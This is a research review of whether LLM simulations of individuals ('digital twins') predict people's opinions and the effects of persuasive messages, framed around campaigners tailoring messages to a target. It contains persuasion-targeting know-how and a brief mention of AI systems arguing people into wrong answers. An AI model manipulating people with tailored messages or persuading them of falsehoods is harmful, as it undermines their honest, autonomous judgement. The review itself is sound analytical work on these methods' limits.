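The table gives each method's accuracy, both as measured and divided by the 79.5% retest agreement. The last column shows how much of the gap between the score from guessing the most common answer and retest agreement each method closes.

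| Information about the person | Answers matched | As a share of retest agreement | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (commonest answer for everyone) | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| A short paragraph they wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Two-hour interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
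| Interview and survey answers, with a model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| Their own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Dividing 72.8 by 79.5 gives 92%, which sounds as if the simulation is nearly as good as the person. But on that measure a method that knows nothing about anybody scores 75%. The gap is a better guide to what the personal information contributes:

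(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 13.5 / 20.2 ≈ 67%

So the simulation's accuracy is about two thirds of the way from the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer to the rate at which people repeat their own answers when asked again. That is still a strong result, because a system can only do better than guessing the most common answer by distinguishing between people.

When the model had only a person's demographics, its answers matched that person's 61% of the time and those of a simulation with no personal information 75% of the time. With the person's interview and survey answers, it matched the person 73% of the time and the generic simulation 64% of the time.

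The familiar claim that these simulations are "85% accurate" comes from the 2024 version of the study and uses the ratio to retest agreement. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) quotes similar figures from Park and colleagues of 86% with interviews and surveys and 74% with demographics alone, so most of the reported accuracy was possible without an interview.

Retest agreement is also not a strict upper limit on a model's accuracy. Suppose Ana is undecided about a statement and would agree with it on 80% of days. Her answers on two separate days match with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, but a model that always predicts "agree" is right 80% of the time. The model does better because Ana's second answer varies as randomly as her first, while its prediction stays the same. A user model could therefore, in principle, score above 79.5% on this survey, and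 even if it only reached retest agreement, there might still be more to learn about the person.

Some of the simulation's success comes from finding answers that people had already given in another form. According to Park and colleagues, the interviews contain the answer to about one scored question in ten and give a basis for inferring the answer to about another four in ten. For instance, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The interviews give no clear basis for answering the remaining half.

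Richer information also made predictions of personality more accurate. Simulating people from their demographics gave an average error of 0.65 points on a five-point scale across five traits, the same as predicting the average score on each trait for everyone. Using the interview and survey answers together reduced the error to 0.47. People's own scores differed by 0.30 between the two sittings.

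The interview and survey answers did not help predict choices in economic games, where participants decided, for example, how much real money to share with a stranger or contribute to a common pot. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and the participants' own retest error was 0.21. The simulated players tended to make the choices that would earn them the most, which real players often didn't. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews capture the values people express but may not capture how people act on them when money or reputation is at stake. A campaigner who wants donations, not just stated support, would have the same problem.

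### What remains after the average answer

Tests of simulated respondents on new topics gave less favourable results. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 studies with 1,784 people who had already answered more than 500 questions about themselves. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 each person's earlier answers and had it predict 164 new outcomes, including attitudes towards hiring algorithms and willingness to share a particular article.

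The accuracy score measures how close each prediction came to the person's actual answer. On a scale from 1 to 7, predicting 6 for someone who answered 5 scores 0.833. The simulations averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for predictions from demographics alone, 0.734 for predictions made with no personal information, and 0.629 for random answers.

Peng and colleagues also measured, for each question, the correlation between simulated and real answers across people. This shows whether people who gave higher answers also received higher predictions. The correlation averaged 0.197, compared with 0.145 when the simulations used only demographics. For answers with a roughly bell-shaped distribution, a correlation of 0.2 means that if you pick two people at random, the simulation puts them in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

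Two simulations can be equally accurate but differ in how well their predictions correlate with people's answers. Peng and colleagues imagine two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A simulation given only demographics predicts 3 for both, while one given more information predicts 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, so the accuracy is identical, but only the second simulation shows which person feels less in control.

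Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, developed this point by splitting each answer into parts:

answer = item mean + stable personal deviation + noise

The *item mean* is the average human answer to a question. Suppose people rate their support for a carbon tax at 55 on average, and Ana answers 30, a deviation of −25. If her answers would average 34 over many repeated askings, −21 of that deviation is stable and −4 is noise. A user model can improve on the item mean only by predicting the stable −21, because no information about Ana could help predict the noise.

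Using four public datasets, including the one from Peng and colleagues and a US election survey, Ahn and colleagues subtracted the item mean from the real answers and from the predictions, then measured how much of the variance in the real deviations the predictions explained. The results ranged from 1.8% to 10.8%. In all four datasets, guessing the item mean for everyone was more accurate than the language model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100.

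Noise does not account for most of this failure. One of the datasets, Twin-2K-500, includes people who answered the same questions twice, usually about four weeks apart. In that dataset, 61.2% of the variance in deviations was stable, but the model explained only 5.3% of the variance. A person's own earlier answer would explain about 37%, since people's two answers had a correlation of 0.612 once the item means were removed (0.612 squared is about 0.37).

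Most of what the model missed was specific to particular questions. Some people generally give higher ratings than others, but this accounted for only 6.4 of the 61.2 percentage points. The other 54.8 came from stable differences in how each person answers particular questions. For example, someone might like jazz more and cilantro less than most people do, and hardly any general description of that person would reveal both. The model recovered about a third of the general tendency and a tenth of the question-specific part. The question-specific part concerns the opinions a person holds before receiving any message, so it is separate from the person-by-message difference.

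More detail about the person improved the predictions, which started out very weak. In the data from Peng and colleagues, the explained variance rose from 0.1% with no description to 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with all the earlier answers. After fine-tuning (further training on examples) on human answers, the simulated answers to each question varied about as much as real ones, but they matched individual people's answers less accurately.

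The personal records contained more useful information than the language model used. Ahn and colleagues fitted ridge regression, a simple statistical method, to the same records, but it was also trained on other participants' answers to each question. It explained 9.0% of the variance in the data from Peng and colleagues and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, two to three times as much as the language model. A company that has asked thousands of its users a question could predict everyone else's answers the same way.

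### Why the estimates differ

The choice of measure explains part of the disagreement. Olivier Toubia and colleagues built Twin-2K-500 and reported that their simulated respondents were close to 90% as accurate as a retest, whereas Peng and colleagues found that simulations of the same people did poorly at telling them apart. Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the earlier calculation and found that the simulations reached 89.0% of retest accuracy, while guessing the average answer to each question reached 92.6%. Both earlier findings were correct. Most real answers are near the average, so the simulated answers could be close to them without telling people apart well.

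But the measure can't explain all of the difference. The gap calculation that gives Park and colleagues' simulation 67% can be repeated on Twin-2K-500, where the simulation scored 72.7, the item mean 75.6 and the retest 81.6. The simulation scored below the item mean, so it closes none of the gap between the item mean and the retest. The comparison is rough because these scores measure closeness instead of exact matches, but only Park and colleagues' simulation clearly beats a guess that ignores the person.

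The relevance of the personal data to the question probably matters more. Park and colleagues predicted answers to a survey of social and political attitudes by combining other answers to the same survey with an interview about people's lives and their views on current issues. Peng and colleagues also had long records, but over half of their questions measured personality, and most of the rest covered reasoning, economic preferences and reactions to prices. Knowing how organized Ana is and how she values a delayed payment may help very little in predicting whether she'd object to an algorithm reading her job application.

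Park and colleagues also trained decision trees, a standard statistical method, on participants' demographics and other survey answers. The trees matched 72.6% of the held-back answers, almost the same as Claude Opus 5.5 with the interview included. They had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the target question, but the result still suggests that much of the predictive signal comes from correlations between survey answers, and that this level of accuracy doesn't require a deep understanding of the person.

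Accuracy also varied greatly by subject within Twin-2K-500. On ten questions about people's support for policies, the simulation recovered 13.4 percentage points of question-specific variance, about a quarter of the 55.7 that were stable. On 29 other questions, it recovered 0.4 of 49.7 points, less than 1%. Attitudes to policies are often related to party, ideology and one another, so a general description of someone is more useful for predicting them. Ahn and colleagues could not tell whether the descriptions lacked information relevant to the other questions or the model failed to use it.

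Not every political opinion is easy to predict. Peng and colleagues found lower correlations on political outcomes than on others. They studied questions such as how people view someone who donates to both parties, which is harder to infer from a person's party than support for an ordinary policy. A carbon tax is closer to the ten policy questions, so Ana's opinion of it should be among the easier ones to predict.

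The remaining difference between the studies is the model used, and the evidence on how much it matters is mixed. Park and colleagues got better results with Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model. The main results from Peng and colleagues and from Twin-2K-500 come from GPT-4.1 and its smaller version. But GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1 on the questions from Peng and colleagues. When Park and colleagues gave the interviews and surveys to Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller open-weight model, it matched 69.0% of answers without any extra training. Replacing it with Opus 5.5 added 3.8 points, whereas giving Opus 5.5 the interviews and surveys instead of demographics added 12.4. On this evidence, better information improved accuracy more than a better model did. A clean test would run the newest models on the outcomes from Peng and colleagues, but neither that study nor Ahn and colleagues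 tested a model as recent as Opus 5.5 on them.

### How good a persuader's user model could be

Few persuaders will get a two-hour interview with their targets, but they may not need one. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, leaving around 1,300 words, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. By the gap measure, the shortened transcripts closed 39% of the distance to retest agreement, compared with 50% for the full ones. Bullet-point summaries of the interviews were almost as accurate as the full transcripts, at 68.7%, so most of the useful information was in what people said rather than how they said it.

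A regular chatbot user could easily write 1,300 words in a week, but they might all be about a broken dishwasher and a trip to Portugal. The interviews were designed to cover a whole life, and random deletion leaves pieces of every part. None of these studies built user models from ordinary chatbot conversations and tested them on people's political opinions. The accuracy of such models would probably fall somewhere between that of the demographic simulations and that of the interview-based ones, depending on what people talk about.

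Accuracy also varies between people. In the studies by Peng and colleagues, the simulations were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or views far from the political centre. More detailed information about each person seems to reduce these differences. When Park and colleagues' simulations used only demographics, accuracy differed by 7.9 points between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups. With interviews and surveys, the gap was 5.2 points, the same as the gap in how consistently those groups answered the survey themselves.

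Current user models predict attitudes well when a long self-description covers them, though they still miss about a third of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching the person's own consistency on retest. They do poorly on questions further from the data, and predictions from demographics alone are barely better than predictions that ignore the person. Hackenburg and Margetts's trial tailored messages using little more than demographics, so its null result leaves the prediction view largely untested, as Teeny and Matz argued. That defence would be much weaker if a trial used two-hour interviews to tailor messages on ordinary political issues and still found no effect.

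## Whether accuracy about answers brings accuracy about effects

A user model could predict Ana's current opinions as reliably as she repeats them when asked again, and still be wrong about how a message would affect her. The simulated effect is the difference between her predicted answer after seeing the message and her predicted answer without it. Her survey answers can reveal errors only in the prediction without the message.

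### When errors cancel

Petyr Perkowski set out the condition for a correct result in a 2025 paper that Hullman and colleagues summarize. Write Z = 1 for the condition with the message and Z = 0 for the condition without it. Perkowski treats a simulated answer as the real answer plus three errors:

simulated answer of person i under Z = real answer of i under Z + η_i + β_Z + noise

The first error, η_i, concerns the person and is the same in both conditions. The simulator may take Ana to be ten points more hostile to the tax than she is, for example. The second, β_Z, belongs to the condition and is the same for everyone, such as a tendency to overreact whenever a prompt contains an argument. The noise averages out to zero. Subtracting the answers without the message from the answers with it removes η_i, which leaves

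simulated average effect = real average effect + (β_1 − β_0)

The simulated effect is right if β_1 equals β_0. Perkowski calls this the treatment-invariant simulation assumption. Otherwise, the error in the effect is the difference between the two.

Suppose a message really moves average support for the tax from 50 to 54, and two simulators try to predict this.

| | Without the message | With the message | Effect | Average error on answers |
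|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 50 | 54 | 4 | |
| First simulator | 40 | 44 | 4 | 10 |
| Second simulator | 50 | 62 | 12 | 4 |

The first simulator's errors cancel when the message's effect is calculated. The second predicts answers more accurately, and is exactly right about the answers people give without a message, but the effect it predicts is three times too large. Anyone who chose between them by comparing their predicted answers with a survey would choose the second.

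Accuracy about answers only loosely limits the error in the estimated effect. If a simulator's average answer is within 15 points of the real average both with and without a message, its estimate of the message's effect can still be off by 30 points, because one average may be 15 points too low and the other 15 points too high. That limit is too loose to be useful for a message that shifts the real average by 4 points.

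Perkowski's equation also suggests why a better user model might improve predictions of opinion without improving predictions of persuasion. Longer interviews give the simulator more information about Ana, so they should mainly reduce η_i, which cancels out of the effect anyway. They reduce the error in the effect only if they also make the simulator's responses to messages more like people's.

Perkowski also considers a simulator in which the two errors multiply, so that it overreacts most for the people it misjudges most. The average effect is then right only if the product η_i(β_1 − β_0) averages zero across people. In this version, reducing the error about each person shrinks the error in the effect, so anyone who thinks prediction is enough has a reason to expect better user models to help. Experiments are needed to determine which version is closer to the truth.

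### Climate messages in 62 countries

Li and Ji measured both kinds of accuracy on the same simulations. They started from an experiment that had randomly assigned 59,508 people in 62 countries to one of 11 climate interventions or to none. Some participants read about the consensus among climate scientists or about changing social norms, and others wrote a letter to future generations. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and the number of trees, up to eight, that people earned through a work task. Li and Ji put all three on a scale from 0 to 100.

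Three language models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) then simulated every participant. Each prompt described the person's demographics, household possessions, political orientation and estimate of the scientific consensus. If the person had received an intervention, the prompt included its text. For comparison, Li and Ji used two regression methods trained on real participants' answers.

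| | Language models | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Average error on a person's answers | 24.3 to 26.1 points | 23.0 to 23.7 points |
| Average error on the effect of an intervention | 8.7 to 9.4 points | 4.3 to 4.4 points |

The language models' errors were only 1.07 times as large as the regressions' on answers, but 2.1 times as large on effects. Predictions of tree planting had by far the largest errors of both kinds, but the same pattern held for belief and policy support separately.

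The models did not reliably predict effects well in the countries where they predicted answers well. The rank correlation between the two errors was 0.10, where 1 would mean the countries came in the same order on both. Only Chile, China and Portugal were among both the ten countries where GPT-4o-mini predicted answers best and the ten where it predicted effects best.

Part of this weakness may come from the experiment rather than the models. Dividing 59,508 people among 62 countries and 12 conditions leaves about 80 in each group. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, the observed effect in a country would differ from the true effect by about 3 points on average through chance alone. Even a forecaster that knew every true effect would appear to make errors, so the real link between the two kinds of accuracy may be stronger than 0.10. The comparison with the regressions also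 looks worse for the language models, because much of the regressions' 4.3 points could be noise that nobody could have predicted.

Li and Ji's results on prompts are harder to explain by noise. They compared several prompts using only people who had received no intervention, as a persuader with survey data but no experiment would have to. The prompt that fitted those people best included real answers from six similar participants. In the full test, it gave all three models their lowest error on answers, yet it made the predicted effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Claude 3 Haiku's error on the tree-planting effect rose from 8.4 points to 44.2.

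Another prompt instructed the model to infer the person's values, beliefs and norms before predicting an answer. This made the predicted effects more accurate in eight of the nine combinations and reduced the overall error to between 5.4 and 5.8 points. But its results on answers were mixed, so someone choosing prompts by how well they predicted answers would not reliably have picked it.

The models' errors seem to come partly from overstating how closely people's actions follow their attitudes. Belief in climate change correlated only 0.11 with trees planted among real participants, but 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulations and 0.75 with the prompt about values. Li and Ji also rewrote three interventions to remove or reverse their persuasive force. The simulated effects on belief and policy support generally shifted in the expected direction, but the effects on tree planting followed no clear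 pattern. The models' predictions of attitudes therefore did respond to the content of a message, which is more encouraging for a campaigner who wants Ana's stated support than for one who wants her to act.

Two more climate experiments, with a total of 20,785 participants, also showed no consistent link between accuracy about answers and accuracy about effects. In Li and Ji's simulations, then, checking the answers was a poor way to find out which effects to trust. But all three models were small and are now old, and their profiles contained far less information than a two-hour interview. Larger models might predict effects much better. The evidence is also limited to average effects on one broad topic.

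### Forecasting the results of experiments

Language models have done much better at predicting which experiments will produce large effects. Hewitt, Ashokkumar, Ghezae and Willer (2024) used GPT-4 to simulate 70 preregistered survey experiments on Americans. According to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real average effects. The correlation was about as high for unpublished studies that could not have been in the training data, so the accuracy did not come only from memorized results. GPT-4 matched or beat human forecasters, and *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* reports that it was often more reliable than experts.

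This is evidence that a model trained on text has learned something about what changes people's answers. It doesn't contradict Li and Ji, because some of the errors they measured don't affect a correlation. If a simulator makes every effect five times too large, or adds three points to each, its correlation with the real effects stays the same. Hullman and colleagues note that GPT-4 did overestimate effects in the 70 experiments.

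In a larger test, Cui and colleagues (2025) simulated 156 psychology and management experiments. The correlation between simulated and human effects was about 0.5. The models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But where people had shown no significant effect, the simulations produced one in up to 83% of cases, depending on the model. A persuader who tested a useless message on such a simulation would often conclude that it worked.

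Park and colleagues ran the same kind of test with much richer user models. They repeated five published experiments, including one on how a person's perceived intent affects the blame others assign, with both their participants and simulations of them. When the simulations were built from interview and survey answers together, the simulated effects correlated at 0.92 with the real ones but were typically 4.9 times too large. They were 8.2 times too large when the simulations used only demographics.

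Richer information therefore did make the effect sizes more realistic. Some of that improvement came from measuring effects in standard deviations. Simulated answers usually vary less than real ones, so dividing by their standard deviation makes an effect look bigger. On survey questions, the standard deviation of the demographic simulations' answers was about 70% of the real one. If the ratio was similar in the experiments, it would have inflated the effects by a factor of about 1.4, which leaves most of the exaggeration unexplained.

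The correlation of 0.92 is weak evidence about whether the user model matters. It comes from only five experiments, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.99. Simulations given only a short paragraph by the participant also reached a correlation of at least 0.91, although they predicted survey answers no better than guessing the most common one. General knowledge about people was apparently enough to rank these experiments, and knowing more about the particular participants made no visible difference.

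Exaggeration is harder to correct because it isn't consistent. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) reports a case in which raw predictions recovered only 39% of the human effect, though adjusting them with human data closed the gap. The paper also proves that a simulator can recover effects without reproducing human answers perfectly, but adds that, for a new intervention, nobody can generally verify the necessary assumptions without human results. Li and Ji similarly suggest using simulated effects to screen ideas before testing them on people. A campaign could simulate a hundred messages, try the best ten in a small experiment and discard the simulated numbers.

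Even this screening may work less well than a correlation of 0.85 implies, because ten competent appeals for a carbon tax may differ less in their effects than experiments on unrelated subjects do. Suppose a simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 3 points. If the real effects have a standard deviation of 6 points, the correlation between predicted and real effects will be about 0.9. If they have a standard deviation of 1 point, the correlation will be about 0.3, even though the simulator's errors are the same size.

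### From average effects to one person

A persuader who could rank messages perfectly by their average effects would know which one to send to everybody. To tailor messages, the persuader would also need to know how the effects differ between people, and forecasts of those differences have been weaker. In the study by Hewitt and colleagues, GPT-4's predictions correlated only weakly with the real differences in effect between demographic groups, such as men and women. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) likewise found that simulations can reproduce the presence and direction of an effect, but not necessarily its size or how strongly it varies across groups.

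Ana and Ben show how little the averages settle. Suppose that either message would really move either of them by 4 points, and that a simulator makes these predictions:

| | Real effect: Ana / Ben | Simulated effect: Ana / Ben | Real average | Simulated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 4 / 4 | 8 / 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Story | 4 / 4 | 0 / 8 | 4 | 4 |

Both simulated averages are exactly right, so the simulator would pass any test that compares average effects. A persuader who relied on it would send Ana the facts and Ben the story, expecting to double the effect, but would gain nothing. If the real and simulated columns were swapped, the simulated averages would still be exactly right, but the persuader would miss an opportunity to tailor the messages.

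Perkowski's condition covers averages too. His basic model assumes that the message moves everyone by the same amount, so tailoring can't help in that model. To choose between two messages for Ana, the persuader needs the simulator's error about her to be the same after either message. Errors of +4 for her and −4 for Ben cancel in the average but make the choice unreliable for both.

Simulating the same person under both conditions produces a predicted effect for each individual. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (Laudy, 2026) proposes simulations of this kind and checks that separate the causal quantities that data can test from those that depend on assumptions. Experiments can test predicted average effects, including averages within groups of people like Ana, but they still can't test the predicted effect on Ana herself.

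### Predicting who will change their mind

Data from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, come close to recording individual effects. People post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. A delta links a reported change in one person's view to one message, which neither a survey answer nor an average effect does. But it is only the poster's own report, and posters who ask for counterarguments may be unusually open to them.

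*Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* tests its profiles on these deltas. A language model reads the post, a comment and the poster's profile, and predicts whether the comment will earn a delta. A system searches the poster's history and writes the profile. The researchers trained this system to make the predictions correct, so the profiles did not have to be good general descriptions of the person.

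For Llama-3.3-70B, the profiles raised the F1 score, which combines the share of real deltas that the model finds with the share of its predicted deltas that are real, from 33% to 47%. But they barely improved how often the model ranked a comment that earned a delta above one that didn't, from 65% to 68%. For GPT-4o mini, this ranking accuracy fell slightly. F1 depends on how readily a model predicts a delta, so some of Llama's 14-point gain may come from predicting deltas less sparingly.

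The model reached 65% from the post and the comment alone, so most of what it could predict required no history of the poster. The three extra points from adding that history may not all reflect a match between person and message, because the test compares comments on posts by different people. Someone's history could simply show that they change their mind easily.

Profiles built from demographics did worse than the trained ones for every model tested. The information that made a profile useful varied with the context. Information about how someone reasons was associated with better predictions on posts that made political judgements and worse predictions on posts that made moral or social judgements. Past comments on the same topic as the post were more common among the least useful records than among the most useful.

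Which past comments were useful also depended on the model making the predictions. The researchers scored each comment by how much it helped each of three models, and the models' rankings were almost uncorrelated, with correlations from −0.005 to 0.083. A comment that revealed what persuades its writer should help any competent predictor at least somewhat. The low correlations suggest that the profiles partly compensate for a particular model's tendencies, though noisy scores could also produce them.

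Language models also judge arguments differently from people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta, which marks a reply that changed someone's view. Each model played the role of the poster and judged separately whether each reply had changed its view. GPT-5.5 did best, with about 59% of its judgments correct, compared with about 54% for GPT-4o-mini. Random guessing would score 50%, since half the replies had succeeded.

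The models had similar total error rates, but some changed position too rarely and others too often. They shared other biases. Posters were more likely to award a delta to replies that introduced new material, whereas the models favoured replies that stayed close to the wording of the original post. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. They agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with the posters, so a persuader who relied on the consensus of several models would still make many of the same errors.

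The models had no information about the posters beyond the post itself, so this was a test of user models built on very little information. But the two replies in each pair went to the same poster, so a general sense of which arguments work should have helped to tell the replies apart, and it helped only a little. That counts against the idea that reading millions of arguments teaches a model to respond to them as people do, at least for the models tested.

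### When the target is simulated too

Researchers often test persuasive systems on simulated people because testing on real people is slow and expensive. The results can look like strong evidence for tailoring arguments to the person. In *Ψ-Bench*, Han, Du and colleagues (2026) had ten language models try to persuade simulated clients, each following a detailed profile. In debates, the models' scores for persuasive effect rose by an average of 18% when they could read the client's profile.

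A persuader in this position has the same profile that guides the model playing the client. If the profile describes the client as "results-oriented", that model will tend to respond well to practical arguments, whether or not real people who fit the description do. The benchmark used the same model, DeepSeek-v3.2, to play the clients and to score the conversations, so any error in how it represents such people could affect both the clients' replies and the scores.

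Han and colleagues checked both the judge and the simulated client against real ChangeMyView discussions. When the judge read full discussions, it scored a successful case above an unsuccessful one 96% of the time. When the simulated client wrote the poster's last reply in place of the real one, the figure fell to 67%, or 61% if the client had no profile. So the judge could detect a change of mind, but the simulated client's replies often didn't show one when the real person had changed their mind. The researchers also compared simulated clients with five real people in 50 conversations, and the effect scores correlated at about 0.45. That is moderate agreement from a very small sample, and the same language model did the scoring.

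The choice of simulator can change which persuader appears to be best. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) included a persuader that only repeated that a statement was true or false. Simulated people produced by ordinary prompting shifted their views more in response to this repetition than to arguments from GPT-5. In one conversation about internet censorship, a simulated person's agreement rose from 2.7% to 3.0% after GPT-5's arguments, but to 92% after repetition.

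The researchers built an alternative target that stores a network of related beliefs and updates it by explicit rules after each message. They ranked six persuaders, five of them frontier language models, against each kind of target. Bare repetition ranked first or second against the two kinds of prompted target and last against the belief network.

Another language model rated the belief network's conversations as much more humanlike, which is some evidence that the belief network is the more accurate simulation. But when the researchers compared the simulators' final beliefs with those of real people who had started from similar positions, the differences between simulators were too small to be decisive. At least one of the rankings must be wrong about people, but the study does not establish which one is right.

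A company that trained a persuader against the ordinary simulated targets might get a system that repeats itself. Adding personal detail to the targets' profiles would not prevent this, because the error is in how the targets respond to messages.

### Reminders for students

A field experiment on financial aid shows what baseline predictions can contribute once researchers have measured real effects. In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2024) studied more than 53,000 community college students in New York. Students have to renew their federal aid applications every year, and the researchers randomly chose some to receive texts and emails urging them to do so. In 2017, the reminders raised the share who applied by the priority deadline from 37% to 43%.

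Athey and colleagues asked what would have happened if the college could have reminded only half the students. They could estimate this without a new experiment because chance had decided who got a reminder within any group of students. Reminding a random half would produce half the benefit of reminding everyone. Another option is to predict which students are unlikely to apply and remind them, since they seem to need it most.

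| Which half gets the reminder | Share of the total benefit |
|---|---|
| Students least likely to apply without one | Less than a third |
| Students chosen at random | 50% |
| Students with the largest effects, estimated directly from their characteristics | About 68% |
| Students with the largest effects, estimated from their predicted baseline | About 75% |

Reminding the students predicted to be least likely to apply without a reminder worked worse than ignoring the predictions. Many of them were apparently so far from applying that a text message made no difference. Athey and colleagues cite a similar result by Ascarza (2018), in which a company did considerably worse by aiming a retention offer at the customers most likely to leave than by choosing customers based on the offer's estimated effect on them.

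Yet the method in the last row used the same baseline predictions. It combined them with the simple assumption that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of applying by the same factor, which was estimated from the experiment. If the factor is 1.3, a student with a 50% chance of applying goes to 56.5%, while one at 5% reaches only 6.4% and one at 95% reaches 96.1%. The method therefore targets students in the middle. It did at least as well as estimating effects directly from age, grades and other characteristics, although the two methods' confidence intervals overlap. Baseline outcomes are easier to predict than effects, and a good baseline prediction can condense many facts about a person into one useful number.

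The college could not have learned from the predictions how to use them. Before the experiment, someone could have argued for reminding the least likely applicants, who had the most room to improve, or the most likely, who needed only a little encouragement. Only the experiment showed that reminding the least likely applicants would do badly.

The reminders were also a single programme, so these results concern whom to contact, not what to tell them. To apply the method to tailoring, a campaign would randomly assign people to the factual message or the story, then estimate how the advantage of one over the other varies with the opinions the user model predicts. This would show which predictions, if any, matter for choosing a message. The experiment might need to be very large. Even with about 25,000 students in the 2017 data, Athey and colleagues found that their direct estimates of who benefited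 most were noisy, and the difference in effect between two competent messages may vary less from person to person than the effect of a reminder does.

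## Whether people differ in which message moves them

Tailoring can help only as much as people differ in which message moves them, however good the user model is. Researchers can look for such differences between groups without a user model, by testing many messages on many people.

### How much tailoring could gain

An illustrative formula, not taken from any published study, shows what the gain depends on. Suppose a campaign has K messages about a carbon tax that work equally well on average, but for any one person some work better than others. These person-by-message differences are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s. A user model predicts them, and its predictions have a correlation of r with the true values.

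When the model rates a message z standard deviations above average for Ana, the message's true advantage for her is r × s × z on average. The persuader sends the message with the highest z. The highest of K draws from a standard normal distribution has an expected value c, which is 0.56 for two messages, 1.16 for five and 2.51 for a hundred. So

gain from tailoring ≈ r × s × c

If s is 2 points, r is 0.3 and there are five messages, the gain is 0.7 points. Perfect predictions would raise it to 2.3 points. The table gives the gain in points for other values of s and r, again with five messages.

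| Size of the differences (s) | Weak predictions (r = 0.1) | Moderate predictions (r = 0.3) | Perfect predictions (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| 2 points | 0.23 | 0.70 | 2.33 |
| 5 points | 0.58 | 1.74 | 5.82 |

A gain of 0.58 points can mean that people barely differ and the persuader knows exactly how, or that they differ a great deal and the persuader knows almost nothing about how. A trial of tailoring measures only the product of r and s, so a null result can't show which of them is small. The pooled gain of 0.43 points that *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports from personalization is ambiguous in the same way. Teeny and Matz blame disappointing results on a low r, while people who doubt the value of tailoring blame a low s. Deciding between these explanations requires a separate estimate of s.

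Real messages also differ in overall strength, and this makes tailoring less valuable. Let b be the standard deviation of the messages' average effects. A persuader who sends everyone the strongest message already gains b × c over picking one at random. Choosing for each person by strength and predicted fit together gains √(b² + r²s²) × c, so tailoring adds only

[√(b² + r²s²) − b] × c

If b is 1 point, the gain of 0.7 points in the earlier example shrinks to 0.19. A message that is strong for everyone will usually still be the best choice for Ana, even if a generally weaker one suits her slightly better.

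Researchers know more about b than about s. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 617 advertisements that US campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. The standard deviation of the advertisements' true effects on vote choice was 1.5 points in the 2018 races for lower offices, 0.5 points in such races in 2020 and 0.3 points in the 2020 presidential race. Common theories of persuasion did little to predict which advertisements were strong, so campaigns had to run experiments to find out. If s is 2 and r is 0.3, tailoring among five advertisements would add about 0.13 points in the 2018 races and 0.43 in the presidential race, compared with showing everyone the strongest advertisement and assuming the campaign already knew which one that was.

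Differences in persuadability don't enter the formula, although studies often report them as evidence that people respond differently. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, re-examined published studies and concluded that persuasive effects vary widely. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, a 2026 paper on AI systems that argue for wrong answers, found that people who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, by 3.9 percentage points per standard deviation of that trait.

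### Political advertisements and party

*The small effects of political advertising are small*, by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, reports the largest test designed to look for such differences in a single election. It covered 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign in 59 randomized experiments with 34,000 people. Participants watched one or two campaign advertisements or a car insurance commercial, then rated the candidates and said how they would vote. On average, an advertisement moved a candidate's favourability by 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5. It moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points in the intended direction, which was too little to distinguish from zero, and the effects on vote choice had a standard deviation of 2 points across experiments.

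The advertisements moved Democrats, Republicans and Independents by similar amounts overall, but different advertisements could still have worked best on each. Coppock and colleagues estimated each advertisement's effect separately in six groups, defined by party and whether people lived in a battleground state. If all six groups responded alike to each advertisement, the group effects would vary no more than the advertisements' average effects do.

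For vote choice, that is what happened. The standard deviation was 2 points for both the averages and the group effects, and a formal test found no sign of extra variation. For favourability, the standard deviation was 0.07 for the averages but 0.15 for the group effects, and the test clearly rejected the hypothesis that all the group effects were equal. Removing the variation between averages leaves √(0.15² − 0.07²), or about 0.13.

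Coppock and colleagues describe this variation as small, and 0.13 is only about 3% of the length of the scale. But it is more than twice the average effect, so tailoring could affect favourability more than the paper's title suggests. Some of the variation may not be real, because dividing a weekly sample of 1,000 among four conditions and six groups leaves about 40 people in each cell, which makes it easy to underestimate how much of the variation is due to chance.

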